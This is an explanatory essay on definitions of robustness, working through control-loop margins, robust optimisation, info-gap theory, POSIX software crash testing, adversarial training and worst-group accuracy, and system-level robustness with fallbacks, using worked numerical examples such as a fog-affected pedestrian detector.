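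Real plants respond differently to slow and fast disturbances, so engineers repeat the test at every frequency. Let S be the factor by which the loop scales a disturbance at a given frequency, and let T = 1 − S. Schuster multiplies S by a weight wP, which is larger where the specification is stricter, and T by a weight wI, which gives the relative error of the model. The conditions at each frequency are:

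- Nominal performance: |wP S| < 1
- Robust stability: |wI T| < 1
- Robust performance: |wP S| + |wI T| < 1

If both terms equal 0.6, the loop performs well with the nominal plant and is stable with every plant in the set, but the sum is 1.2, so at least one plant in the set breaks the specification. If both terms are below 0.5, robust performance follows. The conditions also imply that an engineer can't demand good performance at a frequency where the model may be wrong by more than 100%.

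In one of Schuster's examples, a standard tuning rule gives a controller gain of 1.13, which makes the loop unstable with one of the more extreme plants that the designer considers possible. Lowering the gain to 0.31 just satisfies the test for robust stability, although with that plant the gain could go up to 0.58 before the loop became unstable. The test is stricter than necessary for this plant because it covers a larger, mathematically simpler set of plants.

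Optimising a controller for the nominal model doesn't guarantee robust stability. In the 1970s control engineers could design a controller that minimised the average of a quadratic cost, and they had proved that it tolerated substantial errors in the plant's gain if it could measure all the plant's variables exactly. In practice, the controller often has to estimate some of the variables from noisy measurements, using a Kalman filter. In 1978 John Doyle showed by a counterexample that a controller that relies on this filter has no guaranteed margin for such errors in gain.

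Doyle's plant has only two variables. Let f be the strength of the controller's feedback and d the strength of the filter's corrections. If the actuator delivers m times the force that the filter assumes, the loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

With d = f = 100, these conditions confine m to the range from 0.9902 to 1.0001, so an actuator 0.02% stronger than specified makes an optimal loop unstable. The range becomes arbitrarily narrow as d and f increase, which happens when the designer expects stronger disturbances or puts less weight on control effort. Doyle concluded that engineers had to check the margins of each design individually.

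### From Wald's rule to robust optimisation

Around 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald developed a theory of decisions in which a cautious decision-maker picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. This rule is called maximin when the outcomes are payoffs and minimax when they are losses. Robust optimisation applies the same caution to constraints as well. Wang and colleagues describe it as making the objective as good as possible in the worst case while requiring the constraints to hold even then. They date its origins to the 1950s and its main growth to the 1990s.

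Consider a workshop that has 14 machine hours a week and makes two products. It earns $5,000 for each batch of the first and $4,000 for each batch of the second, and it can sell at most 5 batches of the first and 4 of the second. A batch of the second product takes 2 hours. A batch of the first should also take 2 hours, but it may take anything from 1 to 3, depending on the raw material. With x batches of the first product, y of the second, and a hours per batch of the first, the problem is:

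- maximise 5x + 4y
- subject to ax + 2y ≤ 14 for every a from 1 to 3, with x between 0 and 5 and y between 0 and 4

If the workshop assumes a = 2, the first product earns more per hour, and the best plan is to make 5 batches of the first product and 2 of the second, for $33,000. But if each batch of the first product takes 3 hours, this plan needs 19 hours, and the workshop can't complete it.

The robust version has infinitely many constraints, one for each value of a, but they reduce to a single one. Because x can't be negative, ax + 2y is largest at a = 3, so any plan that satisfies 3x + 2y ≤ 14 satisfies all the others. When a batch of the first product takes 3 hours, the second product earns more per hour, so the workshop makes as much of the second as it can sell. That is 4 batches, which take 8 hours and leave 6 hours for 2 batches of the first product. The robust plan earns $26,000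 and fits into 14 hours at every value of a in the range. The guarantee costs the workshop $7,000. Much of the work in robust optimisation is finding similar reductions for larger problems, so that a computer can solve them.

A designer often doesn't know the true condition and so can't build the uncertainty set around it. Wang and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to centre the set on an estimate instead. Distance is symmetric, so if the estimate lies within ε of the truth, the truth lies within ε of the estimate and is therefore in the set. The workshop's range is built this way, with an estimate of 2 hours and ε = 1. The guarantee depends on ε being large enough. If a batch of the first product takes 3.5 hours, the robust plan needs 15 hours and fails.

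### Info-gap theory: how far conditions may stray

Designers sometimes have an estimate but no defensible value for ε. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for this situation. The designer starts with the threshold and works out how wrong the estimate could be before the design breaks it. Write Ξ(α) for the set of all conditions within a distance α of the estimate. The robustness of design x is then

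α̂(x, t) = the largest α for which h(x, ξ) ≤ t for every ξ in Ξ(α)

In the water tank, the estimate of g is 1 and the size of the multiplier may be at most 0.5. The controller with K = 1 tolerates an error in g of 0.5 in either direction, and the one with K = 1.3 tolerates 0.15. The controller with K = 0.5 has a robustness of zero, because it exactly halves the error when g = 1 and any reduction in g makes it too slow. These tolerances rank the controllers without requiring a decision about how uncertain g is.

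In *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, Ben-Haim (2005) works through the example of a cantilever, a beam supported at only one end. The beam's length, width and mass are fixed, and the designer chooses how its thickness varies along its length. The nominal load is uniform. The loss is the greatest bending stress anywhere in the beam, and the threshold is the stress the beam must not exceed.

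For a given mass, the best shape tapers in a straight line from the support to nothing at the free end, which makes the stress equal along the whole beam. Ben-Haim then lets the real load differ from the nominal load p by up to α at each point. The worst such load is p + α everywhere, and the stress grows in proportion to it. If s is the stress under the nominal load and the limit is c, the largest tolerable α satisfies s(p + α)/p = c, so

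α̂ = p(c/s − 1)

Suppose the nominal load is 1,000 newtons per metre and causes a stress of 100 megapascals. The beam tolerates an extra 300 newtons per metre if the stress limit is 130 megapascals, but no extra load if the limit is 100. Ben-Haim treats this as an example of a general rule that a design with the best possible performance has no robustness if the requirement is set at that level. He therefore advises engineers to require somewhat less than the best and use the resulting freedom to increase robustness.

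The rule is correct, but the cantilever example doesn't show that an optimal shape is fragile. For a given mass, the straight taper has the lowest stress and the highest robustness at every stress limit. Its robustness is zero only when the limit equals its predicted stress, and a worse shape would also have zero robustness if the limit equaled its own predicted stress. The conflict in this example is between a low stress limit and tolerance for extra load.

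The method is most useful for calculating how much material a safety margin requires. To make the beam tolerate a load that exceeds the nominal one by a fraction f, with the stress limit still at s, Ben-Haim thickens it uniformly along its whole length by √(1 + f) − 1 times the original thickness at the support. For f = 0.3, this adds 14% of that thickness and makes the beam 28% heavier. Ben-Haim presents this as one simple solution among many, and the formula for robustness leads to a lighter one. Increasing the original thickness by 14% at every point gives the same tolerance and adds only 14% to the mass.

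Ben-Haim says this is not an ordinary worst-case analysis, because α has no upper limit and so no load is the worst. The calculation still involves finding the worst load within each distance α, and critics doubt that the method differs much from older ones. The method fits the threshold form of the worst-case definition, since a design performs acceptably under every load in Ξ(α) exactly when its robustness is at least α.

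### Software that must not crash

Software engineers define robustness in a similar way. Shahrokni and Feldt (2013) quote the IEEE's glossary of software engineering, which defines robustness as the degree to which software works correctly when its inputs are invalid or its environment is stressful. SEBoK gives the same definition and attributes it to a 2010 ISO/IEC/IEEE standard. The definition doesn't mention nominal performance, so the software may slow down or refuse a request under stress, as long as that counts as correct behaviour.

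Checking for correct behaviour normally requires a detailed specification, which buyers of off-the-shelf software rarely have. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) describes Ballista, a system that avoids this problem by setting a lower threshold and checking only that a component "doesn't crash, doesn't hang". One reason for their concern was the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which reused navigation software from Ariane 4 that couldn't handle the new rocket's flight conditions.

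Kropp and colleagues tested 233 functions from POSIX, a standard set that programs use to request services such as reading a file. They prepared test values for each type of input, and Ballista combined them automatically. The values for whole numbers included 0, −1 and the largest number the computer could store. The values for files included a file that the system had already deleted. The function that reads from a file takes three inputs, with 13, 15 and 16 test values, which makes 3,120 combinations. For the few functions with more than 5,000 combinations, Ballista tested a sample.

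The test values included both valid and invalid inputs, because one invalid input can hide the effect of another. On several systems, a request to write zero bytes succeeded whatever the other inputs were, but a request to write some bytes from a non-existent memory location crashed the program.

Each test ran in a separate process. The operating system reported whether the process had ended abnormally, and a timer detected hangs. Kropp and colleagues graded the failures by severity, from a crash of the whole system, through a hang or crash of the test program, to a missing or misleading error message. This first version of Ballista couldn't detect faulty error messages. The results for four of the ten operating systems were:

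| System | Functions tested | Functions with no failure | Average failure rate | Functions that crashed the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIX 4.1 | 186 | 58% | 9.99% | 0 |
| Linux 2.0.18 | 190 | 55% | 12.54% | 0 |
| Irix 6.2 | 226 | 58% | 12.62% | 1 |
| QNX 4.24 | 206 | 37% | 22.69% | 0 |

AIX had the lowest failure rate of the ten and QNX the highest. Two other systems, HP-UX and LynxOS, also had one function that could crash the whole machine.

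The average failure rate does not measure worst-case performance. Kropp and colleagues calculated the share of failed tests for each function and averaged these shares. They left out crashes of the whole system because such crashes destroyed some of the records. By this measure, Irix did much better than QNX. But a buyer who cared most about the worst outcome would rank QNX higher, since a single call could crash Irix so badly that it needed a manual restart. If robustness requires every function to pass every test, none of the ten systems was robust.

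The threshold was too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. On one system, two functions that jump to an address supplied by the program failed every test, although the POSIX standard doesn't require them to survive a bad address. But a function that returned a wrong answer without warning passed.

Later work covered part of this gap. In *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*, Koopman and DeVale (2000) tested 15 systems and also looked for missing error messages. Depending on the system, 55% to 76% of the tests with exceptional inputs produced an error code, as they should. Another 18% to 33% crashed the function, and about 6% to 19% gave no sign that anything was wrong. Single calls completely crashed five of the systems. The most common causes were invalid memory addresses, numbers that were too large, and attempts to read past the end of a file. In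 *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API*, Shelton, Koopman and DeVale (2000) ran over two million Ballista tests on six versions of Windows and found Windows 95, 98 and CE vulnerable.

Such tests can disprove a worst-case claim but can't prove one, because a function that passes 3,120 tests may still fail on an untested combination of inputs. The control engineer's inequalities and the workshop's constraint at a = 3 cover every condition in the set, but only because each problem has a simple enough mathematical form.

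### Adversarial training and worst groups in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use the worst case both to train models and to score them. In adversarial training, the uncertainty set contains all small perturbations of an input, and the model's loss measures how wrong its answer is. Let x stand for the model's adjustable numbers, uᵢ for a training image, yᵢ for its correct label, and δ for a perturbation no larger than ε. Training then aims to

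minimise over x the average over i of [the largest loss(x, uᵢ + δ, yᵢ) over all permitted δ]

Training alternates between two steps. First, for each image in a small batch, an algorithm searches for the perturbation that increases the loss most, usually by repeatedly changing the pixel values in the direction that raises it. Second, the training program adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the altered images.

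The first step can be solved exactly for a very simple model. Suppose a model computes the score 2u₁ − u₂ from the brightness of two pixels, u₁ and u₂, and reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1, the most damaging change lowers u₁ by 0.1 and raises u₂ by 0.1, which reduces the score by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The model would then miss a pedestrian whose original score was 0.25 but still detect one whose score was 0.4. In a large network, the search is only approximate, so it may miss the worst perturbation.

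Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Unlike a test of whether predictions change, it counts consistent mistakes as failures. Researchers usually measure it with a set of attacks, so the published figure is an upper limit that a better attack can lower. Robust accuracy takes the worst case for each image and then averages across images, so a figure of 75% means that the model misclassifies a quarter of the images, either under attack or without one.

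Researchers usually test the robustness of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, by changing each colour value by up to 8/255 of its full range. In 2017 an influential adversarially trained model classified 87% of unaltered images correctly, but only about 46% under the attacks of the time. By the start of 2025 the best published accuracy under attack was about 75%, against stronger attacks. Wang and colleagues' 2026 tutorial still treats adversarial training as the characteristic method of modern robust machine learning.

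Distributionally robust optimisation protects against a change in the overall mix of data instead of a change in each input. The uncertainty set M contains probability distributions, and the designer chooses x to

minimise over x the largest average loss over all distributions P in M

Wang and colleagues use the example of a radio receiver whose designer knows the signals' behaviour only from a limited number of test transmissions. The designer estimates a distribution from these transmissions, and M contains all distributions close to that estimate.

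The three invented pedestrian detectors show how this approach lies between average and worst-case performance. With fog 1% of the time, detector C has an average miss rate of 1.23% and B has 2.82%. Suppose the carmaker thinks fog may be more common and clear weather less common. Each extra percentage point of fog in place of clear weather adds 0.19 points to C's average and 0.06 to B's. If fog may be present up to 10% of the time, the worst averages are 2.94% for C and 3.36% for B, so C is still the better choice. If the limit is 20%, the worst averages are 4.84% for C and 3.96% for B, so B is better. If M contains every possible mix of weather, the worst mix for both detectors is permanent fog, and the result is the same as comparing their ordinary worst cases over weather conditions.

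This last case is the basis of worst-group accuracy. Researchers divide the data into groups, such as types of weather or combinations of object and background, and report the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Worst-group accuracy is 88% for detector A, 92% for B and 80% for C. To improve it, a training program can give more weight to the group that currently has the highest loss.

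In a 2019 test, a model had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the training pictures showed waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. With ordinary training, the model was right about 97% of the time on average but only 60% of the time in its worst group. Worst-group training, combined with a strong penalty on complicated models, raised accuracy in the worst group to about 85% and left average accuracy at about 97%.

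Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that somebody has defined. Detector B misses 8% of pedestrians in fog. If a fifth of the pedestrians in fog are children, it could be missing 5% of the adults and 20% of the children. A report that groups the results only by weather would then give a worst-group accuracy of 92%, even though accuracy for children in fog would be 80%.

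## Robustness of a whole system across its operating context

Most worst-case tests cover a single component, such as a controller or a detector. Whether a car stops for a pedestrian, however, depends on more than its detector. The mission-level view therefore applies the worst-case standard to the whole system, including its operators and fallbacks. A mediocre component can be good enough if the rest of the system catches its mistakes. Operators can also misunderstand a component, which can make even an excellent one inadequate.

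### Origins in space and defence engineering

Ryan (1993) already stated this view explicitly in *Robustness*, a technical paper from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The paper calls a system robust if it accommodates variability "without unacceptable degradation" and also achieves the best combination of operating cost, reliability, maintainability and performance. The definition covers the whole system, including its manufacture, launch facilities and operations. Ryan also considered defining robustness as insensitivity to variations in requirements, environment, manufacturing and operations, but rejected this as unrealistic because a spacecraft has to balance too many conflicting requirements.

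The space shuttle was the main example of what happens when a system lacks this kind of robustness. Ryan called its performance superb, but preparing it took several thousand staff, and every launch needed its own analysis of the flight path and the loads on the vehicle. Operations became expensive because engineers had designed the shuttle for high performance on a limited development budget.

Ryan's definition doesn't quite guarantee acceptable performance under all operating conditions. It calls for designs that allow for variations of up to three standard deviations, and a normally distributed quantity exceeds that range about once in 370 cases. If a launch depends on 20 such quantities that vary independently, at least one will be out of range on about 5% of launches.

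Defence engineers took up the idea in 2004, when the US Air Force sponsored a workshop on robustness. The Air Force's head of acquisition told the participants that the average programme overran by 36% and that engineers were handling changes in requirements badly. Rhodes (2004) reports in *Air Force/LAI Workshop on Systems Engineering for Robustness* that the participants wanted systems that would work reliably when threats and environments changed and could adapt to new missions. They recommended that engineers develop a system's architecture against a list of threats, scenarios and environments, not for one fixed design.

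Under a similar principle, Britain's Ministry of Defence requires its AI systems to perform as expected "within acceptable performance parameters". The ministry must keep reviewing and testing those parameters, particularly when a system learns or enters a new context. *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development*, a training page for the ministry's project teams, treats this as reliability. It describes robustness separately, as the ability to handle situations outside the intended design without failing catastrophically. Together, these set a normal threshold for expected conditions and a more lenient one for unexpected conditions.

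### From the mission to the component

Engineers have described different parts of the procedure in different fields. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Define the mission and the outcomes that would be unacceptable.
2. Describe the operating context.
3. Derive requirements for the components.
4. Test the system across the operating context.
5. Add fallbacks or limits on use where the system fails, and test again.

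The first step concerns outcomes rather than errors. A car that misses a pedestrian in one camera image may detect the same person a tenth of a second later and stop in time. A car that brakes for every shadow may never hit anyone, but it won't get its passengers to their destination. The definition of the mission must therefore cover both the harm the system must avoid and the service it must deliver.

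In *Robustness*, a 2021 report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, Kazman, Bianco and colleagues call software robust if it meets four conditions. It must behave acceptably in normal operation over its lifetime, behave acceptably under stress, be able to recover from or adapt to states outside its specification, and be able to evolve with only minor changes when its environment changes. They point out that a definition like this has no measure or pass criterion, so nobody can use it to decide whether a particular system is robust enough.

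Their remedy is to write each requirement as a scenario with six parts: a source, a stimulus, the affected part of the system, the environment, the response, and a measure of the response with a threshold. In an invented scenario for a self-driving car, fog (the source) reduces the contrast of the camera image (the stimulus) during normal driving (the environment). The driving software (the affected part) must switch to a slow mode (the response) within two seconds in at least 95% of cases (the measure and threshold).

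The operating context also includes the people who use the system. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, considers a system trustworthy only if it does its job well, avoids undesirable behaviour, and works with people who can be relied on to use it correctly. One of Tate's examples is software designed to help doctors find cancers in medical images. It improved their performance in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection, and some patients had worse outcomes. One explanation is that the doctors behaved differently when they knew they were in an experiment. Testing the software alone could not have revealed this problem.

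The description of the context also limits any later claim. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) stresses that a safety argument for a system is useful only in its intended context, including the assumed faults and threats, and that it must make explicit what is not guaranteed. Goodenough (2011) likewise held that a component's context of use determines whether its behaviour is appropriate. A detector that misses 12% of pedestrians may be tolerable in a warehouse robot that moves at walking pace, but not in a car on a motorway.

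### How often a neural network may miss a sign

Setting requirements for a machine learning component is difficult because a trained network always makes some errors, and someone must decide how many are acceptable. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) calculates this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a restricted area of an airport. A neural network searches each image from a forward-facing camera for a No Entry sign, and another program uses several images to decide whether to confirm the sign.

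The pilots should see the sign themselves, so the warning is only a backup. A missing warning therefore counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows with a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour. Engineers divide this allowance among the system's parts with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an unwanted event. After they adjust for the number of signs an aircraft passes, the part that detects signs may fail in at most one taxi operation in 5,000.

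The aircraft's speed limits how many images the system can use. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. If detection starts 85 metres from the sign, the network has about 1.2 seconds to confirm it. Pai uses a sequence of 12 images and confirms the sign if the network detects it in any 6 or more of them.

Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. The system fails if the network misses it in 7 or more of the 12. If the misses are independent,

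P(failure) = the sum, for m from 7 to 12, of C(12, m) pᵐ(1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ

where C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives a failure probability of about one in 20,000. The network may therefore miss the sign in one image out of ten and still leave the system well within its limit.

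Pai's formula also reveals an error in an earlier analysis of the same braking system. That analysis allowed the network to miss 19% of images and treated five detections as enough for confirmation. According to the formula, that combination fails about once in 2,500 operations, twice the permitted rate.

Testers can only estimate the network's true miss rate from a sample. The required miss rate of 0.1 is 0.024 below the limit, and Pai allows half of this gap, 0.012, for error in the estimate. Testers need at least 26,393 independent images to keep the error within that margin with 99.9% probability. Pai notes that this figure is pessimistic because it comes from a bound that holds for any distribution of the data.

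The weakest assumption is that misses are independent. Consecutive images show almost the same scene, so a network that misses a faded sign once will probably miss it again. Pai concedes this but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements if testers verify the system on realistic, correlated images.

That condition is essential. Suppose the network misses all 12 images in one approach out of 1,000, perhaps because the sign is dirty, and misses 5% of images in the other approaches. Its overall miss rate is about 5.1%, which meets the requirement of 10%, but the system fails at least once in 1,000 approaches, five times the limit of one in 5,000. The requirement for single images therefore can't replace the one for the whole sequence. Testers would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that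 limit.

Pai leaves perturbed images to future work but proposes that engineers include them by adding abnormal inputs to the description of the operating conditions and reserving part of the permitted error for them. But the limit would still be an average. If 1% of taxi operations take place in fog and the system never fails in clear air, it could fail in 2% of the foggy operations without exceeding one failure in 5,000 overall. At an airport where half the operations were foggy, the same system would fail in one in 100 operations. A claim of acceptable performance everywhere therefore needs a separate limit for fog.

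### Testing, fallbacks and limits on use

The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the goal of testing as "trusted mission capability across complex operational environments". It calls for repeated evaluation as a system's capabilities grow, because autonomous systems have few or no human operators to correct them.

Kazman and colleagues distinguish two ways to evaluate a system. Engineers can work through particular scenarios, which gives precise results for only those scenarios. They can also use general measures, such as average time between failures or repair time, which cover the whole system but don't show which scenario is dangerous. Kazman and colleagues recommend starting with scenarios, while the design is still easy to change, and adding measurements once engineers have a model or a working version of the system.

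Ryan also wanted engineers to test hardware until it failed, because a calculated margin may differ from the real one. The measured limits then become limits on use. For example, a launch team can measure the wind one or two hours before a launch and postpone the launch if the wind exceeds what the rocket can withstand. The rocket then no longer has to fly in high winds. However, postponing may delay the launch too long for a mission to a planet that is within reach for only a few weeks, which could be unacceptable.

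A fallback lets the system keep operating in difficult conditions, usually with reduced performance. Kazman and colleagues describe analytic redundancy, in which a simpler and more robust component backs up a complex one. In a car with power steering, the driver can still steer by hand if the power assistance fails.

The invented detector C needs a fallback because it misses 20% of pedestrians in fog and the threshold is 10%. Suppose the car can recognise fog and hand over to a slow mode that misses only 5%. If it recognises fog a share r of the time, its miss rate in fog is

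5r + 20(1 − r) = 20 − 15r percent

With r = 0.95, this is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 5.75%, so the car passes. It would pass with any r of at least two thirds.

The fallback also changes the ranking of the detectors. Fog is still C's worst condition, but C now misses less there than B's 8%. The range of C's miss rates across the five conditions falls from 19 points to 4.75, below B's 6 points. If B had the same slow mode, it would miss 5.15% in fog but still 6% in glare, so C would keep a small lead.

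The 5.75% miss rate is an average over all fog. In fog that the car doesn't recognise, it still misses 20% of pedestrians. If unrecognised fog counts as a separate condition, the car fails, and better recognition won't change that unless it is perfect. Whether the car passes therefore depends on how finely the claim divides the operating context.

False alarms matter too. Fog is present 1% of the time. If the car also mistakes other conditions for fog in 2% of the remaining time, it spends 0.95% of its total time in the slow mode because of fog and 1.98% because of false alarms, so about two thirds of its slow driving is unnecessary. The false alarms don't affect the miss rate in fog, but they may make the car unacceptable as transport.

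Spacecraft designers face a similar problem with "safe modes", which protect the vehicle by effectively stopping its mission. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) recommends a more gradual response. One program monitors the autonomous system's confidence, and the spacecraft switches to another controller when that confidence is low. Other safeguards change the system's commands only as much as safety requires. These safeguards also save time during tests, because when the system approaches a limit, they can correct it and let the trial continue.

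### Staying unchanged, responding or adapting

Under the mission-level view, it doesn't matter how a system achieves acceptable results. A car might keep pedestrians safe in fog by always driving slowly, by slowing down when it recognises fog, or by learning how far it can see. These are the invariant, responsive and adaptive routes that Jensen and colleagues distinguish.

The best choice depends partly on the measure of performance. Jensen and colleagues note that a vehicle that drives the same way in all road conditions may have stable delivery times, whereas one that slows on an obscured road may have a stable safety record. Neither behaviour keeps both constant, so an engineer has to know which outcome matters most for the mission before deciding what the vehicle should hold steady.

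Other things being equal, Jensen and colleagues prefer invariant systems because such systems need no time to adjust. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 30 metres during a two-second switch to the slow mode. Responsive and adaptive systems, however, can cope with a wider range of changes, and a single system can combine all three approaches. A car might drive as usual in light rain, slow down in fog and gradually learn about a type of dust that its designers never considered.

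Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology extended this idea to changes in what people want from a system. *Defining System Changeability* (Ross, Rhodes and Hastings, 2007) keeps insensitivity as the definition of ordinary robustness but argues that the real purpose of design is "value robustness". *Architecting Systems for Value Robustness* (Ross and Rhodes, 2008) defines this as the ability to keep delivering value to stakeholders despite changes in contexts and needs. In the notation h(x, ξ) ≤ t, the threshold t and even the loss h may change, as well as the condition ξ.

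Ross and colleagues illustrate value robustness with a buyer who has to choose one of four boxes. At first the buyer cares about size and loudness, and ranks the boxes 3, 2, 1, 4 from best to worst. Later colour matters as well, and the ranking becomes 4, 2, 3, 1. If switching is cheap, the buyer should take box 3 and exchange it for box 4 later. If switching is expensive, box 2 may be the better choice, because it ranks second both times. Keeping box 2 is passive value robustness, and switching from box 3 to box 4 is active value robustness.

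The same choice arises with a satellite whose owners may want it to last longer than planned. Designers can give it more capacity than it needs at the start, or make it possible to extend its life later. Ross and Rhodes recommend dividing a system's life into epochs, periods in which its context and users' expectations stay fixed, and comparing designs in each one. A design that does well in many epochs without modification is passively robust. To assess active robustness, engineers also have to calculate the cost of changing the design between epochs.

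Spare fuel and replaceable parts make a satellite easier to change, but they may also make it more expensive, even if nobody uses them. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that buyers with limited budgets may see no benefit in an unused option. Value robustness is also a more demanding standard than the mission-level view with fixed requirements. Engineers can't test today whether a satellite will satisfy a requirement its owners will think of in 15 years, but they can check how expensive certain kinds of change would be.

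### Component tests, disputed thresholds and shared failures

Component builders may object that the mission-level view gives them nothing to test. A company that makes a pedestrian detector doesn't control the car's brakes, its slow mode or its driver, and may not know which car will use the detector.

The system's designers can turn the mission's requirement into component requirements, as in Pai's calculation. For the car in fog, this gives each supplier a number to test against. If detector C misses 20% in fog and the slow mode misses 5%, the fog recogniser has to achieve a recognition rate of at least two thirds. If recognition is already at 95%, the slow mode may miss up to (10 − 1)/0.95, or about 9.5%.

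However, such a number applies only to one design of the whole system. In Pai's case, the permitted miss rate depends on a pilot watching for the sign. If the system had to work without a pilot, a missing warning would be more serious and the limit would be stricter. If the limit were 100 times lower and the rule were still 6 detections in 12 images, the permitted miss rate per image would fall from 12.4% to about 6%. A network that misses the sign in 8% of images would therefore be acceptable only in the aircraft with a pilot.

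The objection is therefore strongest for general-purpose components that their makers develop before the system exists. These makers can still publish separate results for rain, night, glare and fog, so that each buyer can do the calculation for its own system. A single robustness figure would not be enough for that calculation.

Disagreement about the threshold is a problem even when one company controls the whole design. Tate lists the groups with a stake in a self-driving car, including passengers, other road users, insurers, manufacturers and several levels of government. A safety regulator may tolerate less risk of injury than an insurer or a manufacturer would. These groups may also find different evidence convincing. When American Airlines brought the redesigned Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the company's president and relatives of the crew were on the first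 flight. This may have reassured the public, but it gave regulators no information about the aircraft's safety.

Ross and colleagues describe a similar dispute between two professors about flexibility. One considered computer networks flexible and spacecraft inflexible, while the other thought a spacecraft was flexible if engineers could give it a new mission from halfway across the solar system. Ross and colleagues suggest that the professors had different thresholds. One probably accepted changes that cost around ten cents and took a few seconds, and the other changes that cost around a million dollars and took about ten weeks. Once each had stated a threshold, both judgements fit the same definition.

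Stating the thresholds can sometimes settle a practical dispute too. If a carmaker accepts a miss rate of 10% in fog and a regulator demands at most 6%, detector C with its slow mode satisfies both at 5.75%. If a pedestrians' group demands at most 5%, the car fails, and it would only just pass even if it recognized fog perfectly. Disputes are harder to settle when the parties care about different outcomes. Pedestrians may want the car to slow down whenever it might be foggy, while passengers want to arrive on time, and one design may be unable to satisfy both.

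Tate gives the final decision on whether a system may operate to the authority that regulates its use, which needs enough evidence to justify its confidence. This leaves open what the threshold should be. An insensitivity test may let engineers postpone that question, but a city has to answer it before deciding whether to allow the car on its streets.

Shared failures are the most serious technical objection, because a fallback is least useful if it fails at the same time as the component it replaces. The calculation for detector C assumed that its misses were spread evenly over recognised and unrecognised fog. But the densest fog might both hide pedestrians from C and go unrecognised. The following figures compare an even spread with the worst possible overlap, in which as many of C's misses as possible occur in unrecognised fog. C's overall miss rate in fog is 20% in both cases.

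| Share of fog recognised | Miss rate if C's misses are evenly spread | Miss rate with the worst overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.75% | 9.75% |
| 90% | 6.5% | 14.5% |
| 80% | 8% | 24% |

In the worst case, where C misses every pedestrian in unrecognised fog, the car needs a recognition rate of about 94.7% rather than two thirds. It is therefore certain to pass at 95%, though only just, and may fail at 90%. At 80%, the fallback could even raise the miss rate above the original 20%, because it would replace C only in fog where C makes no mistakes.

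The slow mode might also fail in dense fog, especially if it relies on the same camera. Engineers can choose a fallback that fails for different reasons, such as a radar that measures distance without visible light. Two detectors that each miss 8% of pedestrians would together miss 0.64% if their failures were independent, but 8% if both missed the same people. Engineers therefore need to measure how often the two fail together before they rely on the lower figure.

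Adding a backup can also create new ways to fail. Ryan warns that redundancy increases complexity, weight and cost. In a car, the switch between the normal and slow modes could break, or flip back and forth repeatedly in patchy fog. Kazman and colleagues' measures of robustness therefore include how long a switch takes and what share of switches succeed. Testers can measure both by deliberately disabling the main component while the whole system is running.

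A human fallback needs the same kind of test. Tate argues that a self-driving car can't be trustworthy if its driver must suddenly take decisive action after hours of boredom, because people are poor at monitoring a task they take no active part in. A test in which an alert engineer takes over after five minutes would overstate how well this fallback works. A realistic test would put ordinary drivers in the car for several hours and then, without warning, hand them control in fog.

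## Whether either definition implies the other

Neither definition implies the other by itself. Detector A, which misses 12% of pedestrians in all weathers, is completely insensitive to weather but always exceeds an acceptable limit of 10%. A second detector might miss 1% of pedestrians when visibility is at least 100 metres and 9% when it is lower. It would always be acceptable, but a barely noticeable increase in fog could multiply its misses by nine. With further information, each definition implies at least part of the other.

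### From limited change to acceptable loss, and back

Suppose the loss rises by at most l for each unit of distance from the nominal condition:

h(x, ξ) ≤ h(x, ξ0) + l × distance(ξ, ξ0)

The right-hand side stays at or below the threshold t as long as the distance is no more than

(t − h(x, ξ0)) / l

With a nominal loss of 2%, an l of 0.5 points and a threshold of 10%, this distance is 16 units. If one unit is a 1% loss of contrast in the camera image, the detector is certain to pass until fog has removed 16% of the contrast. It may also pass in thicker fog, because l is only an upper limit.

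The missing information is therefore the margin between the nominal loss and the threshold. Detector A has an l of zero, but its margin is −2 percentage points, so it fails even in clear weather. The formula also helps engineers decide what to improve. If the nominal loss is 2%, reducing it by one point extends the safe distance from 16 to 18, while halving l extends it to 32. If the nominal loss is 9%, the safe distance is 2, and either improvement doubles it.

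In the other direction, a miss rate can't be negative, so if a detector's miss rate never exceeds 10%, it can't change by more than 10 points between any two conditions. A worst-case guarantee therefore implies a loose guarantee of insensitivity, but it doesn't limit how suddenly the miss rate changes. If visibility falls from 100.1 to 99.9 metres, the jumping detector's miss rate rises by 8 points, or 40 points per metre. A closer pair of conditions on either side of the jump gives a higher rate, so no finite l bounds the rate for all pairs.

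Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, describe the same difference between two forms of insensitivity. The first limits the change in a network's output to δ for any perturbation up to size ε. The second, a Lipschitz bound, limits the change to L times the size of the perturbation. A network that meets the second limit also meets the first, with δ = εL, but the reverse doesn't hold.

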